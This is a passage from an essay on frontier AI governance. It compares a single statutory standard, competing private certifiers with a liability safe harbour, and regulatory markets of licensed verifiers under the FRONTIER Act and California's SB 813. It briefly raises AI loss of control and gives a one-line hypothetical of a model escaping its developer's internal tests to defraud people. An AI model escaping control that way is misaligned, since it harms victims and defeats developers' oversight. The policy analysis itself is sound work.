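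Khan's objection to the evaluation is harder to answer. An evaluator that can't withhold permission can only advise, and under OpenAI's deadline rule its advice could arrive too late. The rule would also constrain companies least when CAISI was busiest. Disclosure and the threat of lawsuits may be enough for ordinary faults, but neither can undo a catastrophe. Khan accepted that there is a legitimate reason not to put one government censor between a company and the public. She suggested giving an overloaded CAISI a limited extension instead of letting the model through automatically.

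Eight days after OpenAI's proposal, Anthropic proposed a testing system like the one for aircraft, in which the government could block or reverse a release. This is much closer to the full case for a single statutory standard. Some members of Congress also want the government to have the power to stop developers. Crowell & Moring report that the FRONTIER Act would let the Commerce Secretary suspend work on a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would pause advanced development until a federal safety agency existed.

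Other supporters of national rules have different reasons. Schruers, of the technology trade group CCIA, argued in the debate that Keith covered that inconsistent state laws burden small businesses most, and that some might withdraw from the states where compliance is hardest. Alan Butler of the privacy group EPIC wanted Congress to match the strongest state protections. Fiefia, who defended the states' right to regulate deepfakes and fraud, would leave catastrophic risks that cross state lines to the federal government. The three were closer on the risks that matter most here than their dispute over preemption suggests, and none of their positions requires a single prescribed test.

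### One regulator and one detailed rule

Britain's recent debate shows that a single rule-maker can have strong support even when a single detailed rule does not. The country has at least 13 regulators with some responsibility for AI, according to Computer Weekly's *Lack of resources greatest hurdle for regulating AI, MPs told*, and no body coordinates them. In September, the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) called for an AI bill and a new regulator.

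The regulator described in Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI* could test AI systems, approve high-risk ones in advance, block launches, order products off the market, publish mandatory codes of practice and punish companies that ignore them. Developers of powerful models would also have to submit new ones to AISI, which would gain its own legal basis.

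But the committee wanted Parliament to enact broad principles and leave the detail to codes that are easier to update, as Rijo reported. Riskier systems would face heavier duties, so two developers under the same regulator could have to take quite different precautions. The committee did favour a flat ban on developing AI that risks widespread and very serious harm, including by escaping human control.

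The committee's evidence mostly concerned discrimination, privacy and people's ability to challenge decisions made with AI, and was only partly about frontier models. A single regulator would help someone who was turned down for a job by an algorithm and doesn't know where to complain, but that doesn't justify holding every developer to the same biological-weapons test. The Information Commissioner's Office, which enforces data protection law, was also less convinced that the existing rules had failed, and told the committee that AI's challenges to privacy were not "insurmountable under the current legislation".

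The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee looked more closely at frontier AI. It found ten gaps in the British system, including no definition of acceptable risk, no independent checks on companies' safety claims and no power to halt deployment. It wanted the government to decide which risks to accept, but it did not think any single approach was enough. It suggested remedies including a statutory duty on developers to prevent harm, criminal penalties for misuse and an international convention. It also hoped Britain would become a leading exporter of AI assurance, the business of checking AI systems, so it presumably expects private firms to do some of the checking.

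### Whether lawmakers know enough

The strongest objection to a statutory standard is that legislators don't know enough to write one. This is a good reason to keep tests out of the statute. A list of virology questions that challenged the best models two years ago may be useless now, and replacing it would mean waiting for a new act of Parliament.

Legislators can instead set the required outcome and let an expert agency choose the method. The statute might forbid releasing a model that gives a novice substantial help with a biological weapon. In its code, the agency could start with a list of questions and later replace it with a laboratory trial, without another vote. The human rights committee proposed roughly this, and the EU's combination of a general duty and a code works similarly.

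Delegation helps only if the agency knows enough. Khan pointed out that nobody has an accepted way to measure loss of control, or progress towards recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop better AI systems. Definitions can be a problem too. In 2022, Congress passed a law on reporting cyber incidents and left the details to an agency. Four years later, there was still no settled definition of an incident that companies must report.

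Staffing also depends on budgets. The Associated Press's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) put the U.S. testing body's allocation at about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of its British counterpart's. Britain's autumn budget then gave AISI another £120 million, according to techUK's *Budget Bytes*. The June draft of Obernolte and Trahan's bill implied about $100 million a year for the American body. Even at that level, Khan expected the main constraints to be the cost of secure computing facilities and the salaries needed to compete with AI companies for experts. An agency with $10 million a year would be unable to write and enforce a single standard for the whole industry.

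Agencies also have to learn from the companies they regulate. OpenAI wants CAISI to develop measures of recursive self-improvement together with frontier developers, using data the developers share. Khan warned that a neutral statute based on benchmarks written by industry is in effect an industry regime. She would let companies contribute but have the public body keep the final say, publish its methods and have outsiders validate them. She also wants limits on how soon staff can move between the agency and the companies. In the United States, an agency that changes a binding rule normally has to invite public comments and give its reasons, which takes time but lets outsiders challenge the companies' proposals.

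Private standard-setters face most of these problems too. They also have no accepted measure of loss of control, and they would recruit from the same few companies. But they can offer higher salaries, and several of them can try different tests at once. Trying different tests matters most where the science is weakest. For biological weapons and cyberattacks, governments have secret information that private bodies lack, and a well-funded agency could reasonably set a common test. But an agency that prescribed one method of testing for loss of control today would bind the whole industry to a guess.

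## The case for several private standards

If nobody knows how to test for loss of control, several organisations could each try their own method. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposed that private bodies write competing safety standards and that developers choose among them. Developers would receive protection from lawsuits in return for joining.

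Dean Ball wrote the paper as a fellow of Fathom, the nonprofit that sponsored California's SB 813, and then advised the White House on AI. He has since joined OpenAI to work on frontier AI policy, according to Axios' *AI scholar Dean Ball says he's heading to OpenAI* (2026). OpenAI would benefit from such protection, although it opposes blanket safe harbours in its blueprint.

### How the scheme would work

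A legislature would set up a commission to license private bodies that have technical and legal skill and are independent of the industry. Each body would publish its own technical standards for safety and security. A developer could apply to any of them for a certificate, and that body would then audit the developer once a year. The certificate would cover the whole company instead of a single model. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) defends this company-level approach at length.

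In return, the developer would get a safe harbour from tort claims, which are lawsuits seeking compensation for harm, but only when the harm came from misuse by others. If a criminal used a certified company's model to empty 10,000 bank accounts, the victims could sue the criminal. They could sue the company only if it had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, not just careless. If the model instead escaped from the company's internal tests and started defrauding people, the victims could still sue the company. Civil-rights and consumer-protection laws would also still apply.

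A private body could withdraw the certificate of a developer that broke its standards. The commission would re-examine each body periodically and could revoke its licence for negligence. All of that body's clients would then lose their safe harbour, which would give them a reason to avoid a lenient body. But the commission would have no general power to make rules, and Ball would like it to judge applicants only on their technical ability.

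Ball says that developers must meet a "heightened standard of care", but each private body, not the government, would decide what outcome that requires. One might certify a company only if its models gave novices no measurable help with a biological weapon, while another might accept a small improvement. Ball suggests that lawmakers could later set targets for the bodies, such as a maximum number of incidents causing injury or property damage, once there is enough data. That would work for fraud, which is common, but lawmakers would have equivalent data on epidemics only after many had occurred.

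The safe harbour would also be the same whichever body a developer chose, so it would reward developers for joining the system but not for picking a strict body.

### Why Ball wants more than one body

Ball objects to the assumption that regulation must be a monopoly. He argues that Americans usually expect competition to improve a service, and asks "how many goods of similar societal value do we entrust to a monopoly?" A single AI regulator would know less than the companies it oversaw, so its staff would tend to defer to them even without corruption.

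Ball worries at least as much about lobbying by other industries. Lawyers, doctors, teachers and media companies could lose business to AI, and a single powerful agency would give them all one place to lobby. A lawyers' association might persuade the agency to require that a licensed lawyer check every contract a model drafts. Ball thinks legislators should settle such conflicts openly.

Having several bodies would help here, because developers could leave one that the lawyers had won over. It would help much less against pressure from developers, who, unlike the lawyers, are the bodies' clients, so a body that annoys a large developer may lose it. The licensing commission would still be a monopoly, and Ball's main protection against lobbyists there is giving it few powers worth lobbying for.

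Ball also expects competition to hold down the cost of compliance, which he thinks tends to rise as rules accumulate. If one body asks for 300 pages of documents and another can reach the same conclusion from 30, developers will prefer the second. They will also prefer a shorter process that misses problems, so the commission would need a way to tell whether a body is more efficient or just less thorough.

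Ball's argument about experiments is stronger. He expects advanced AI to change how regulators work, for example by letting them write new tests automatically or use AI agents to monitor a developer continuously. Nobody knows yet which of these ideas will succeed. If one body relied on monitoring by agents while another ran laboratory trials with novices, people could compare the results, which they couldn't do if a single agency used only one method. Ball told 80,000 Hours that his big concern is getting locked into a poor arrangement.

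Different bodies could also serve different parts of the industry. Ball mentions start-ups that sell agents built on heavily modified models, and developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. A company that runs its model on its own servers can watch for people asking about pathogens, but the developer of an open-weight model usually can't. A rule that required monitoring would in effect ban open release, so a specialised body could instead test what the model can do after someone removes its safeguards. This is a good reason for a different method, but not for a lower level of safety, because an epidemic would be just as harmful however the attacker got the model.

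Some of Ball's other arguments favour private bodies over a government agency, but apply to a single private body as well as to several. He points to the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces American export controls on AI chips. Although both parties have supported the controls, Congress has underfunded the bureau, and its computer systems are outdated. Ball expects philanthropists to fund private bodies more generously, and private bodies to adopt new technology faster.

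One body might even share information better than several would. Developers that exchange safety findings directly risk breaking antitrust law, so they need an intermediary they trust. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading developers, already has an information-sharing agreement. If five developers each used a different certifier, the certifiers would have to share what they learned with one another despite being competitors.

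Ball first set out the scheme in a blog post, *Putting Private Governance Into Action*, where he considers the complaint that it would produce a patchwork of rules. He answers "yes, and so what?", since each company would deal only with the regime it had chosen. The same nonprofit could also certify companies in many states. That is a fair answer for developers, but it is less helpful to an insurer or a judge comparing two companies' certificates.

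But Ball doesn't think every kind of rule should vary. A communications protocol for AI agents, for example, may be of little use unless nearly everyone adopts it. If having several standards showed that one approach was best, legislators could write it into law, and he would count that as a success.

### Private standards made by consensus

Companies, academics, engineers and civil-society groups have usually negotiated private standards in organisations set up for the purpose. *Taking Standards Seriously* (Mueller and Yoo, 2025) defends these voluntary consensus standards. The organisations differ in who may join and how they vote, but no law compels anyone to adopt their standards. Companies adopt a standard because customers expect it, because their products need to work with other products, or because it records good practice.

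Mueller and Yoo call their approach "second-best". They doubt that a regulator can be expert, quick and democratically accountable at once, because public consultation takes time and experts often have a stake in the result. They therefore compare standards bodies with governments as they are. One of their examples is the Clipper Chip, a US government encryption standard that would have let the police read private messages. Few people adopted it, a researcher found serious flaws, and the government abandoned it within a few years. If a compulsory AI test had similar flaws, every developer would still have to use it.

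Mueller and Yoo describe competition on two levels. Standards compete for users, as when Wi-Fi beat Bluetooth as the usual way to connect devices to a local network because it was faster and had a longer range. Standards bodies also compete for participants. In the mid-1990s Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the World Wide Web, and several browser developers grew tired of slow debates at the Internet Engineering Task Force and founded the World Wide Web Consortium. Mueller and Yoo compare this to families choosing towns in Tiebout's model.

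These examples are weaker evidence for safety standards than for technical ones. People who bought a device with a poor wireless connection noticed the problem and could buy a different one. A developer that adopts a poor test for biological risk may learn only that it passed. The market would then select the test that developers liked best, which might not be the one that best protected the public.

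Private standard-setting can also lead to a single standard. A standard, as Mueller and Yoo define it, is a commonly agreed way of doing something, and consensus bodies usually aim to get everyone to agree on one. Rival standards may compete for a while, but companies tend to converge on one because they benefit from compatibility. The EU, for example, has asked European standards bodies to write "harmonised standards" to support its AI Act, so a private process is meant to supply one common text for use with a statute.

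The private bodies in Ball's scheme would have no comparable reason to converge on one standard. A phone must work with other companies' networks, but an AI developer loses nothing if its rival uses a different virology test. Several standards could therefore last indefinitely unless legislators stepped in, whereas successful consensus bodies would tend to produce a single standard. Someone who wants both private expertise and comparable results has more reason to support Mueller and Yoo's approach than Ball's.

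So far, that approach has produced little that would settle whether a frontier model is safe to release. The oldest international effort, a joint committee of two global standards organisations, has issued dozens of AI standards since 2017, but most concern management, basic concepts and terminology. MLCommons, a consortium of companies and other groups, develops safety benchmarks, and the Frontier Model Forum works on good practice for the largest models. Mueller and Yoo admit that consensus standards don't bind anyone and that industry can capture the process. They think good participation rules and some government support can manage both problems, but government support wouldn't bind a careless developer.

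### Whether the riskiest developer would join

Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI, annotated Ball's blog post in *Dialogue with Dean Ball on his Private Governance Proposal*, and Ball answered some of his comments. Brundage thought the idea had many appealing properties and deserved a serious hearing because the problem was urgent and little else could pass. They reached no conclusion, and Brundage wasn't sure afterwards that he agreed with everything he had written.

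Anton Leicht, an AI policy researcher who shares Ball's preference for a market-driven system, made more definite objections in *Three Notes on Dean Ball's 'Private AI Governance'*. Some of his objections are to private certifiers, and others are to the safe harbour that would attract developers to them. If an objection would still apply with a government agency issuing the certificates, it is an objection to the safe harbour.

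Leicht's first concern is that a company may have little reason to want the safe harbour if it believes it is about to release a world-changing technology. Its managers may expect to become so rich and powerful that a lawsuit would hardly matter. Ball says companies could leave the system at any time. A developer could therefore hold a certificate for years and give it up just before releasing its most dangerous model.

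A company can't pay out more than it owns, so the problem arises even without grand beliefs about the future. Suppose a company worth $50 billion has a model with a one in 5,000 chance each year of causing an epidemic that costs $5 trillion. The expected harm is $1 billion a year, but the company can lose at most $50 billion, so its expected loss is only $10 million a year. If certification cost $20 million a year, protection from epidemic lawsuits alone wouldn't persuade the company to join. Protection from many smaller lawsuits over fraud or stolen data might. The safe harbour is therefore most attractive to companies as protection against the harms that matter least to the case for regulating frontier AI.

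Ball never claimed that his scheme would cover every developer. He argues that governance should aim for a "modicum of order" rather than absolute control over AI development. He also expects corporate customers, especially in regulated industries, to value a government-backed certificate, which would give developers a commercial reason to join. That may attract a company that sells software to banks, but a company that believes it has the most powerful technology in history will expect to find customers easily without one.

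This objection applies to making certification voluntary and rewarding it with a safe harbour, whether a public agency or a private body issues the certificate. It would no longer apply if the law required every frontier developer to hold a certificate from one of the private bodies.

In a longer critique, *Don't Outsource AI Governance Just Yet* (The Dispatch, July 2025), Leicht raised a related objection that does concern private provision, writing that private governance acts mostly after the fact and that nobody in it can stop a reckless release. The claim about timing is too strong, since Ball's bodies would set standards and carry out audits before any harm occurred. But Leicht is right that they couldn't stop a release, because a developer that lost its certificate could still release the model and risk being sued. To let someone block a release, a legislature would have to give that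 power to a public authority or delegate it explicitly.

### Whether the safe harbour is worth its price

Ball believes society would lose little by giving up these lawsuits. He points out that victims of telephone fraud can't sue the phone company. Telephones and electricity have so many uses that making their suppliers pay for every misuse would be like making them pay for the faults of civilisation. He expects AI to become the same kind of technology.

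As Ball himself mentions, many of these industries are among the most heavily regulated in America, but the comparison leaves this out. A power company can't opt out of regulation by agreeing to face lawsuits instead. A model might also give an attacker knowledge they lacked, whereas a phone company doesn't teach anyone how to commit fraud.

Ball's complaints about the courts are more convincing. Judges and juries would have to decide technical questions on which experts disagree, in an order that depended on which accidents happened to reach court. Lawyers also tend to sue whoever has the most money. Ball gives the example of Manus, an AI agent that a Chinese start-up built with models from Alibaba and the American developer Anthropic. If a business using Manus harmed someone, Anthropic would be the easiest company to sue, however little it had contributed to the harm.

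Lawsuits can even discourage developers from disclosing dangers. Suppose a developer discovers an unlikely but serious danger that nobody else knows about and that would be expensive to fix. If the developer keeps quiet, it can later argue in court that the harm was not reasonably foreseeable. A safe harbour would give it less reason to hide the danger, but also less reason to fix it unless its certifier's standards required the fix.

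People harmed by a certified company's ordinary carelessness would get nothing under Ball's scheme. About half of the money paid in American tort cases reaches the injured, he says, compared with an estimated 85% under the federal programme that compensates people harmed by vaccines. But his scheme includes no such programme, so the vaccine figures are a better argument for a compensation fund than for a safe harbour.

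Other scholars disagree about how useful the lawsuits are. An article in Lawfare argues that tort law should have an important but secondary role in governing frontier AI, and that administrative regulation is the better choice if only one is possible. This supports Ball's doubts about courts, but not his preference for voluntary private certificates over an agency. A commentary from the Institute for Law & AI favours punitive damages that reflect the catastrophic risk a system created, even if the catastrophe never happened. It accepts that such a risk is very hard to estimate, but notes that any programme to reduce risk depends on an estimate. Ball's private bodies would face the same difficulty when they wrote their standards.

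Leicht raises another objection, which is that developers would join only if they feared the courts, so the scheme works best if tort law stays unpredictable. Legislators would then have less reason to reform it, and companies working on the next new technology would face the same bad law without a certificate to protect them. Ball had written in a comment that he "rejects the casino" of seemingly random lawsuits. Leicht answered that Ball's scheme would preserve those lawsuits in order to scare developers into joining. Leicht's argument is stronger as long as the safe harbour is the main reason to join.

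Ball has considered giving developers less protection in return for joining. His blog post proposed covering all tort claims in a state, while his paper covers only misuse by others. He also suggests that full protection could stop at a fixed amount of harm, such as $500 million in property damage. Above that, the developer could lose its protection, or the court could presume that it took reasonable care unless the victims proved otherwise. He accepts that some companies might not join if the protection were weaker. But in the example of the $50 billion company, epidemics add only $10 million a year to the expected legal bill, so leaving them out of the protection might not deter many developers.

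Developers may have reasons to seek independent examination even without a safe harbour. In January 2026 Brundage launched a nonprofit, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, to promote outside audits of frontier developers. He told Fortune that companies "kind of write their own rules", according to The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits*. He expects insurers and large customers to start demanding audits even if governments don't. He and more than 30 co-authors also proposed four levels of assurance, from roughly today's limited outside testing to checks rigorous enough to support a treaty. If several auditors used this scale, buyers could compare their results.

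All these objections to the safe harbour would also apply if a public agency offered it, so they are not reasons to prefer public examiners to private ones.

### If AI becomes a national security matter

Leicht's security objection, by contrast, applies to private provision. A government that regards frontier models as strategic assets may not want private examiners to see how they work. It could exempt favoured developers from the scheme, leaving other companies to bear the burden of certification, or it could require the private bodies to protect secrets as carefully as a defence contractor does. Leicht prefers the second option, but the expense would keep new bodies out of the market, and officials could in effect decide which bodies survived.

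Events in 2026 partly supported his view. In *What Should Be Done*, written that June, Ball argued that developers now needed permission in practice to release their best models, even though an executive order on AI and cybersecurity was supposed to create a voluntary testing programme. By his account, the administration had revoked public access to Fable, Anthropic's newest model, and GPT-5.6 appeared to be limited to a small group of American companies at the government's request. A private certificate would not have helped either company if officials considered the model a security threat.

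Ball accepted that the security concerns were legitimate, but he complained that developers couldn't find out what they had to do to get permission and that the government didn't seem to know either. If private bodies had published standards, officials might have been able to adopt them. His 2025 paper had also listed giving models to the government for security testing as a precaution developers might take. The public and private systems could therefore coexist if public experts tested for weapons risks and private bodies dealt with fraud, data theft and other harms. But the private standards would then have little to do with the catastrophic risks that make frontier AI unusual.

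Leicht also fears that officials would lose touch with the technology if private bodies did the everyday work. In The Dispatch he compared these bodies to the credit-rating agencies that gave good ratings to risky loans before the 2008 financial crisis, when serious scrutiny came too late. He would accept private governance only if the government also expanded its own expertise. Ball's June account shows that the United States was far from doing that. The administration had hired a new head of CAISI, the federal testing body, and dismissed him within days. The rest of the staff had reportedly been under a stop-work order for much of the crisis. That supports Ball's warning against depending on a single public agency, but his commission would need people with the same skills to judge which private bodies deserved a licence.

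## The case for one public goal with several licensed verifiers

Under Ball's scheme, a developer can decline to join, and each private body decides how safe its clients must be. In a regulatory market, the law would instead require every covered developer to buy oversight from a licensed private regulator, and government would set the required outcome. The idea predates Ball's. Clark and Hadfield (2020) first described it in a December 2019 draft of *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*, when Jack Clark worked at OpenAI. He now works at Anthropic, which would have to hire such a regulator. Gillian Hadfield is a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University.

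### How a regulatory market would work

*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026), the latest version of the proposal, gives bank fraud as an example of an outcome a government could set. The government might, for instance, let banks' AI systems approve no more than one fraudulent payment in 100,000. One private regulator might write detailed rules and send inspectors, while another might connect its own software to each bank's systems and sample payments automatically. A bank would have to hire one of them, but it could choose the cheaper or less disruptive one and switch later. The government would check the fraud rate among each regulator's clients and could withdraw the licence of a regulator that failed to keep them under the limit.

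The two regulators would compete on cost and efficiency. Each has to show that it achieves the government's outcome to get and keep a licence, which is meant to stop them from competing on how much fraud they tolerate. This works only if the government can measure the outcome.

Private regulators could also impose requirements on their clients and collect fines, under the contract and an authorisation from the government. Hadfield and Clark expect them to invent new tools. A regulator of self-driving cars, for example, might collect data from the vehicles and use machine learning to spot behaviour that makes accidents more likely. Independent companies would take over some of the safety work that AI developers now do themselves, such as red-teaming (trying to provoke a model into harmful behaviour).

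The same regulator could hold licences in several countries, and governments could agree to recognise one another's tests. That would suit frontier AI, because a handful of developers sell the same models around the world. A developer might then have its safeguards against biological weapons examined once instead of ten times, although each government would first have to accept that the others' required outcomes were as strict as its own.

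Hadfield and Clark don't claim that regulatory markets suit every problem. The first version of their proposal discussed two cases that show the limits of mixing public and private regulation: the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis, and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes.

### Why government would set the goal but not the method

Hadfield and Clark say that governments have a "technical deficit". Legislators and officials work with written rules, and it is slow and difficult to turn a phrase such as "reduce systemic risk" into something an engineer can measure. Neither the EU's AI Act nor the American government's voluntary guidelines define an acceptable level of risk or a way to measure it. Governments have hoped that standards organisations would supply the detail. But under ISO/IEC 42001, the main international standard for managing AI, each business sets its own objectives,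 such as fairness, and documents how it pursues them, so the technical decisions go back to the company.

Part of the problem is that a large technology company can outspend public funders of research. Clark and Hadfield noted in 2019 that Alphabet, Google's parent company, had spent $16.5 billion on research and development in 2017. The National Science Foundation, which by its own estimate provided 83% of public funding for computer science research, spent about $6 billion across all sciences. In a market for regulation, investors could fund better tests in the hope of profit, as they already fund better models.

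China is a partial counterexample, because its national standards body quickly wrote concrete tests for generative AI. A developer must keep at least 500 questions that its model should refuse and another 500 that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first set and no more than 5% of the second. Hadfield and Clark say nobody knows yet how these tests affect the quality and cost of the systems. A government can evidently write a precise test, but this one has the same weakness as a fixed list of virology questions.

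Hadfield and Clark use the term "democratic deficit" for the opposite problem, in which governments leave the details to industry. Engineers could settle standards for screw threads and steam boilers among themselves, since everyone wanted boilers to be safe. But many AI standards involve choices on which the public disagrees. For instance, one international document offers statistical measures of bias, although courts, which are ultimately accountable to the public, decide what counts as discrimination by weighing law and evidence. The public also can't easily read such documents. Hadfield and Clark paid about $2,500 for fourteen international AI standards, under a licence that forbade them to share the texts.

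This argument needs some adjustment for catastrophic risk. Everyone wants to prevent an epidemic, just as everyone wants to prevent a boiler explosion, but people disagree about how much risk to accept for the sake of a useful model. A government that wants to fix the democratic deficit has to answer that question itself.

The technical argument has a more serious difficulty. Banks process payments all day, so a regulator of bank fraud soon has a record that officials can check. Verifiers of frontier AI would have no comparable record, because the disasters they are meant to prevent, such as epidemics, are rare. Officials would have to judge in advance whether a verifier's tests would catch a dangerous model, which takes much of the expertise that Hadfield and Clark say officials lack.

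Judging tests is easier than inventing them, because officials can compare rival proposals and try them out. An agency could give every applicant for a verifier's license the same model, which it already knows can help with pathogens, and see which applicants detect that ability. The agency would need some experts to prepare the trial, but fewer than it would need to examine every developer.

### What the FRONTIER Act would require

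The FRONTIER Act comes closer to a regulatory market than any other federal bill. As introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, it sets one required outcome and makes developers in the top tier hire an independent verification organization (IVO), which would use its own methods. An Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license IVOs and would have 180 days to write the licensing rules. An applicant's plan would have to explain its benchmarks and methods, how it would prescribe corrections, how it would keep its tests up to date and who would do the work. Developers' duty to hire an IVO would start no earlier than a year after the first licensed IVO had room for a client, so the duty would never start if no applicant qualified.

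An IVO would see unredacted records and could question staff. It would also assess models that the developer used only internally. It would report at least every six months, or more often if it thought the risks required it. Each report would go to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't receive the final version first and ask for changes.

Suppose an IVO reports that a developer's safeguards against helping with pathogens are too weak. The developer has 14 days to describe how it will respond, and the IVO then has seven days to give an opinion on whether that response is enough. The developer must send the opinion to the Under Secretary and publish a redacted copy of the report. If the model later turns out to have a new ability that invalidates an earlier approval, the IVO must report this within seven days. If the IVO finds an imminent catastrophic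 risk, it must refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours.

But it isn't clear that the developer has to fix anything. The penalties for breaking the verification rules, up to $1 million per violation per day, are for failing to hire an IVO, denying it access, or failing to report honestly. There is no penalty for having inadequate safeguards. A developer could meet its duty to respond by saying that it disagreed with the IVO and planned no changes. The bill requires the Under Secretary to write rules on "circumstances mandating corrective action or loss of license". Those rules might make developers correct problems, but the phrase could also refer only to an IVO's own mistakes.

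IVOs under this bill could recommend, report and refer, but they couldn't fine anyone or order a change, so they would have less power than the private regulators Hadfield and Clark describe.

The Secretary's emergency power might make up for this. The Secretary could suspend work on a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk, first for up to 45 days and then for renewable periods of 90 days. A company that disobeyed could owe $10 million a day. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending catastrophic risk", and a catastrophic risk as any foreseeable and material risk of a disaster on a specified scale. Read literally, these definitions would cover a model with a material chance of causing such a disaster three years from now, though a court might well read "imminent" more narrowly.

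Anthropic's June proposal is clearer about what happens when a developer fails, because it would let the government block or reverse a release. *SB 813* (2026), an analysis for California legislators by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, quotes the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who wants qualified third parties to test every model above a threshold of computing power. This would still allow several verifiers, but a developer that failed would have to do more than respond in writing.

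### How a verifier could lose its licence

The FRONTIER Act relies heavily on the threat of revoking IVOs' licences, because it gives them almost complete immunity from lawsuits over catastrophes. The Under Secretary would have to revoke the licence of an IVO that had submitted a misleading plan, seriously departed from its plan or lost its independence from the industry. Obsolete methods would also be a ground for revocation.

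Most importantly, an IVO would lose its licence if models it had verified failed to reach the required outcome. It could keep the licence only by showing that it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate correction, and that the developer was at fault for not making it.

This exception gives an IVO a good reason to point out a doubtful safeguard. It could lose its whole business if it says nothing and the safeguard fails, but the developer takes the blame if the IVO has recommended an adequate correction. However, the IVO also has a reason to please the developer, which chooses and pays it, so the threat of revocation has to be credible. If the Under Secretary waited for a catastrophe before asking whether a verified model was safe enough, the penalty would come too late to protect anyone, and a lenient IVO might expect never to face it.

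The bill would let the Under Secretary look earlier by ordering, at any time, an additional assessment to "reproduce or validate" an IVO's findings. Nothing in the text prevents a second IVO from doing this work. If it used its own method on the same model and reached a different verdict, the Under Secretary would learn that at least one of the two was wrong. Regular comparisons would do a lot to keep rival methods equally strict, but the bill does not require them.

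### Whether "benefits outweigh risk" is one level of safety

Even careful supervision can't hold rival verifiers to the same level of safety if each interprets the required outcome differently. The bill requires a model's anticipated benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk, but it doesn't specify whose benefits count or what to compare them with.

Suppose an epidemic would cost $5 trillion, and two IVOs agree that a model has a 1% chance of causing one. The expected harm is $50 billion. The first IVO counts everything users would gain from the model compared with having no AI, estimates $100 billion, and passes the model. The second counts only the gain over last year's model, which people could go on using, estimates $20 billion, and fails the model. Both have followed the bill's definition, but in effect the first accepts up to a 2% chance of the epidemic and the second only 0.4%.

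In general, an IVO that estimates the benefits at B and the loss at L will accept any probability below B/L. If estimates of B differ by a factor of five, so do the probabilities that the IVOs accept. Their estimates of the probability itself could differ even more, since nobody has data on epidemics caused by AI. Suppose the first IVO's estimate of B is five times the second's, and its estimate of the probability for the same model is ten times lower. The first IVO could then pass a model even if the second put the probability at almost 50 times its own limit. Developers would have a strong incentive to find out which IVO made the more generous assumptions.

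The test would be lenient even if everybody agreed on the numbers. In the example, the AI model passes with benefits of $100 billion and an expected harm of $50 billion. Suppose a safeguard costing $1 billion would reduce the chance of an epidemic from 1% to 0.1%. The safeguard would prevent $45 billion of expected harm, but the developer could pass without it. In the earlier model of mismatch cost, the best level of precautions was the one with the greatest net benefit. The FRONTIER Act requires only a net benefit above zero, which a developer could achieve with a far less safe level of precautions.

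Medicines agencies also weigh benefits against risks, and this works reasonably well. But they have trial data on both, and one agency judges all the drugs in its market, so a company can't look for an examiner who puts a higher value on its product. Under the FRONTIER Act, there would be several examiners, and they would have much less data.

Weighing a model's usefulness against a possible catastrophe is also the kind of political decision that Hadfield and Clark want governments to make. The bill requires this weighing but leaves it to each private verifier, so on the most important question the bill reproduces the democratic deficit that regulatory markets are supposed to fix.

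The Under Secretary could correct much of this by regulation. The bill calls for minimum requirements for assessments, and for procedures to form panels of experts on particular catastrophic risks, who would advise on licences. The requirements could make every IVO count the same kinds of benefit, compare each model with the same baseline and use the same range of probabilities when the evidence is poor. A maximum probability for each type of catastrophe would be simpler to apply. But benefits are part of the bill's definition, so the Under Secretary probably couldn't leave them out without a change to the statute. As introduced, the bill requires a single outcome, but the level of safety it would produce depends on rules that nobody has written yet.

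### What states could still do

The FRONTIER Act would protect its single outcome by preempting competing state rules, and this preemption would cover more companies than the duty to hire an IVO, which applies only to the top tier. States couldn't place new obligations concerning third-party audits for catastrophic risk on anyone who builds an AI model. A middle-tier company would have to explain in its safety framework how it uses a third party to assess its precautions, but that third party wouldn't need a licence. The bill wouldn't require an IVO to judge whether the precautions were good enough, and the company's home state couldn't require that judgement either.

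States would keep their general laws and their laws on AI use, child protection and the AI systems that state governments buy. Their attorneys general could sign up to receive IVOs' reports and could sue developers that broke the verification rules, so there could be as many as 50 state enforcers alongside the federal one. But they would all enforce the same rules, so states couldn't penalise a developer merely for having weak safeguards.

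### How California's bill lost its public goal

California legislators replaced the text of SB 813, originally a bill about how long occupational therapists must keep their records, with a scheme much like Ball's (CalMatters, *SB 813*, 2026). The attorney general would have designated private bodies to certify AI models, each body with its own plan for "acceptable mitigation of risk".

At first, certification would have been an affirmative defence, so a developer could have defeated a claim for injury or property damage by showing that its model was certified. The next version weakened this to a rebuttable presumption, under which a court would have presumed that the developer took reasonable care unless the victim proved otherwise. Legislators later dropped the presumption too.

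By June 2026 the bill had become a voluntary version of a regulatory market. A seven-member commission would have published two tiers of standards, a lower one for compliance with state law and a higher one for systems that substantially exceeded it. IVOs would have been the auditors qualified to apply the higher tier. The Omidyar Network, a supporter, praised the bill for having the state set outcomes and independent experts check whether AI systems achieved them.

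The California Chamber of Commerce objected that no seven people could know enough about health care, finance, cybersecurity and everything else the standards would cover. This objection applies the technical deficit argument to the public half of the scheme. The committee's analysis suggested adding staff or having working groups draft individual standards for the commission to consider.

The version the governor signed on 9 September drops the commission and the two tiers, and has the state's Government Operations Agency designate IVOs instead. The law takes effect in January, but the agency has until 1 January 2028 to write the application requirements and the criteria, so the first IVO may be more than a year away. Applicants will submit their own benchmarks and methods. An IVO may accept payment at market rates from the company it assesses, provided the payment doesn't depend on the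 result.

The signed law doesn't require any particular outcome. An IVO has to show expertise in assessing risks and choosing ways to measure them, but the state doesn't set a limit on acceptable risk. One IVO could accept a small increase in a novice's ability to make a pathogen while another rejected any increase, and both could keep their designation. Developers also don't have to hire an IVO. The law therefore lacks both features that distinguish a regulatory market from Ball's scheme, and it offers developers much less than Ball would.

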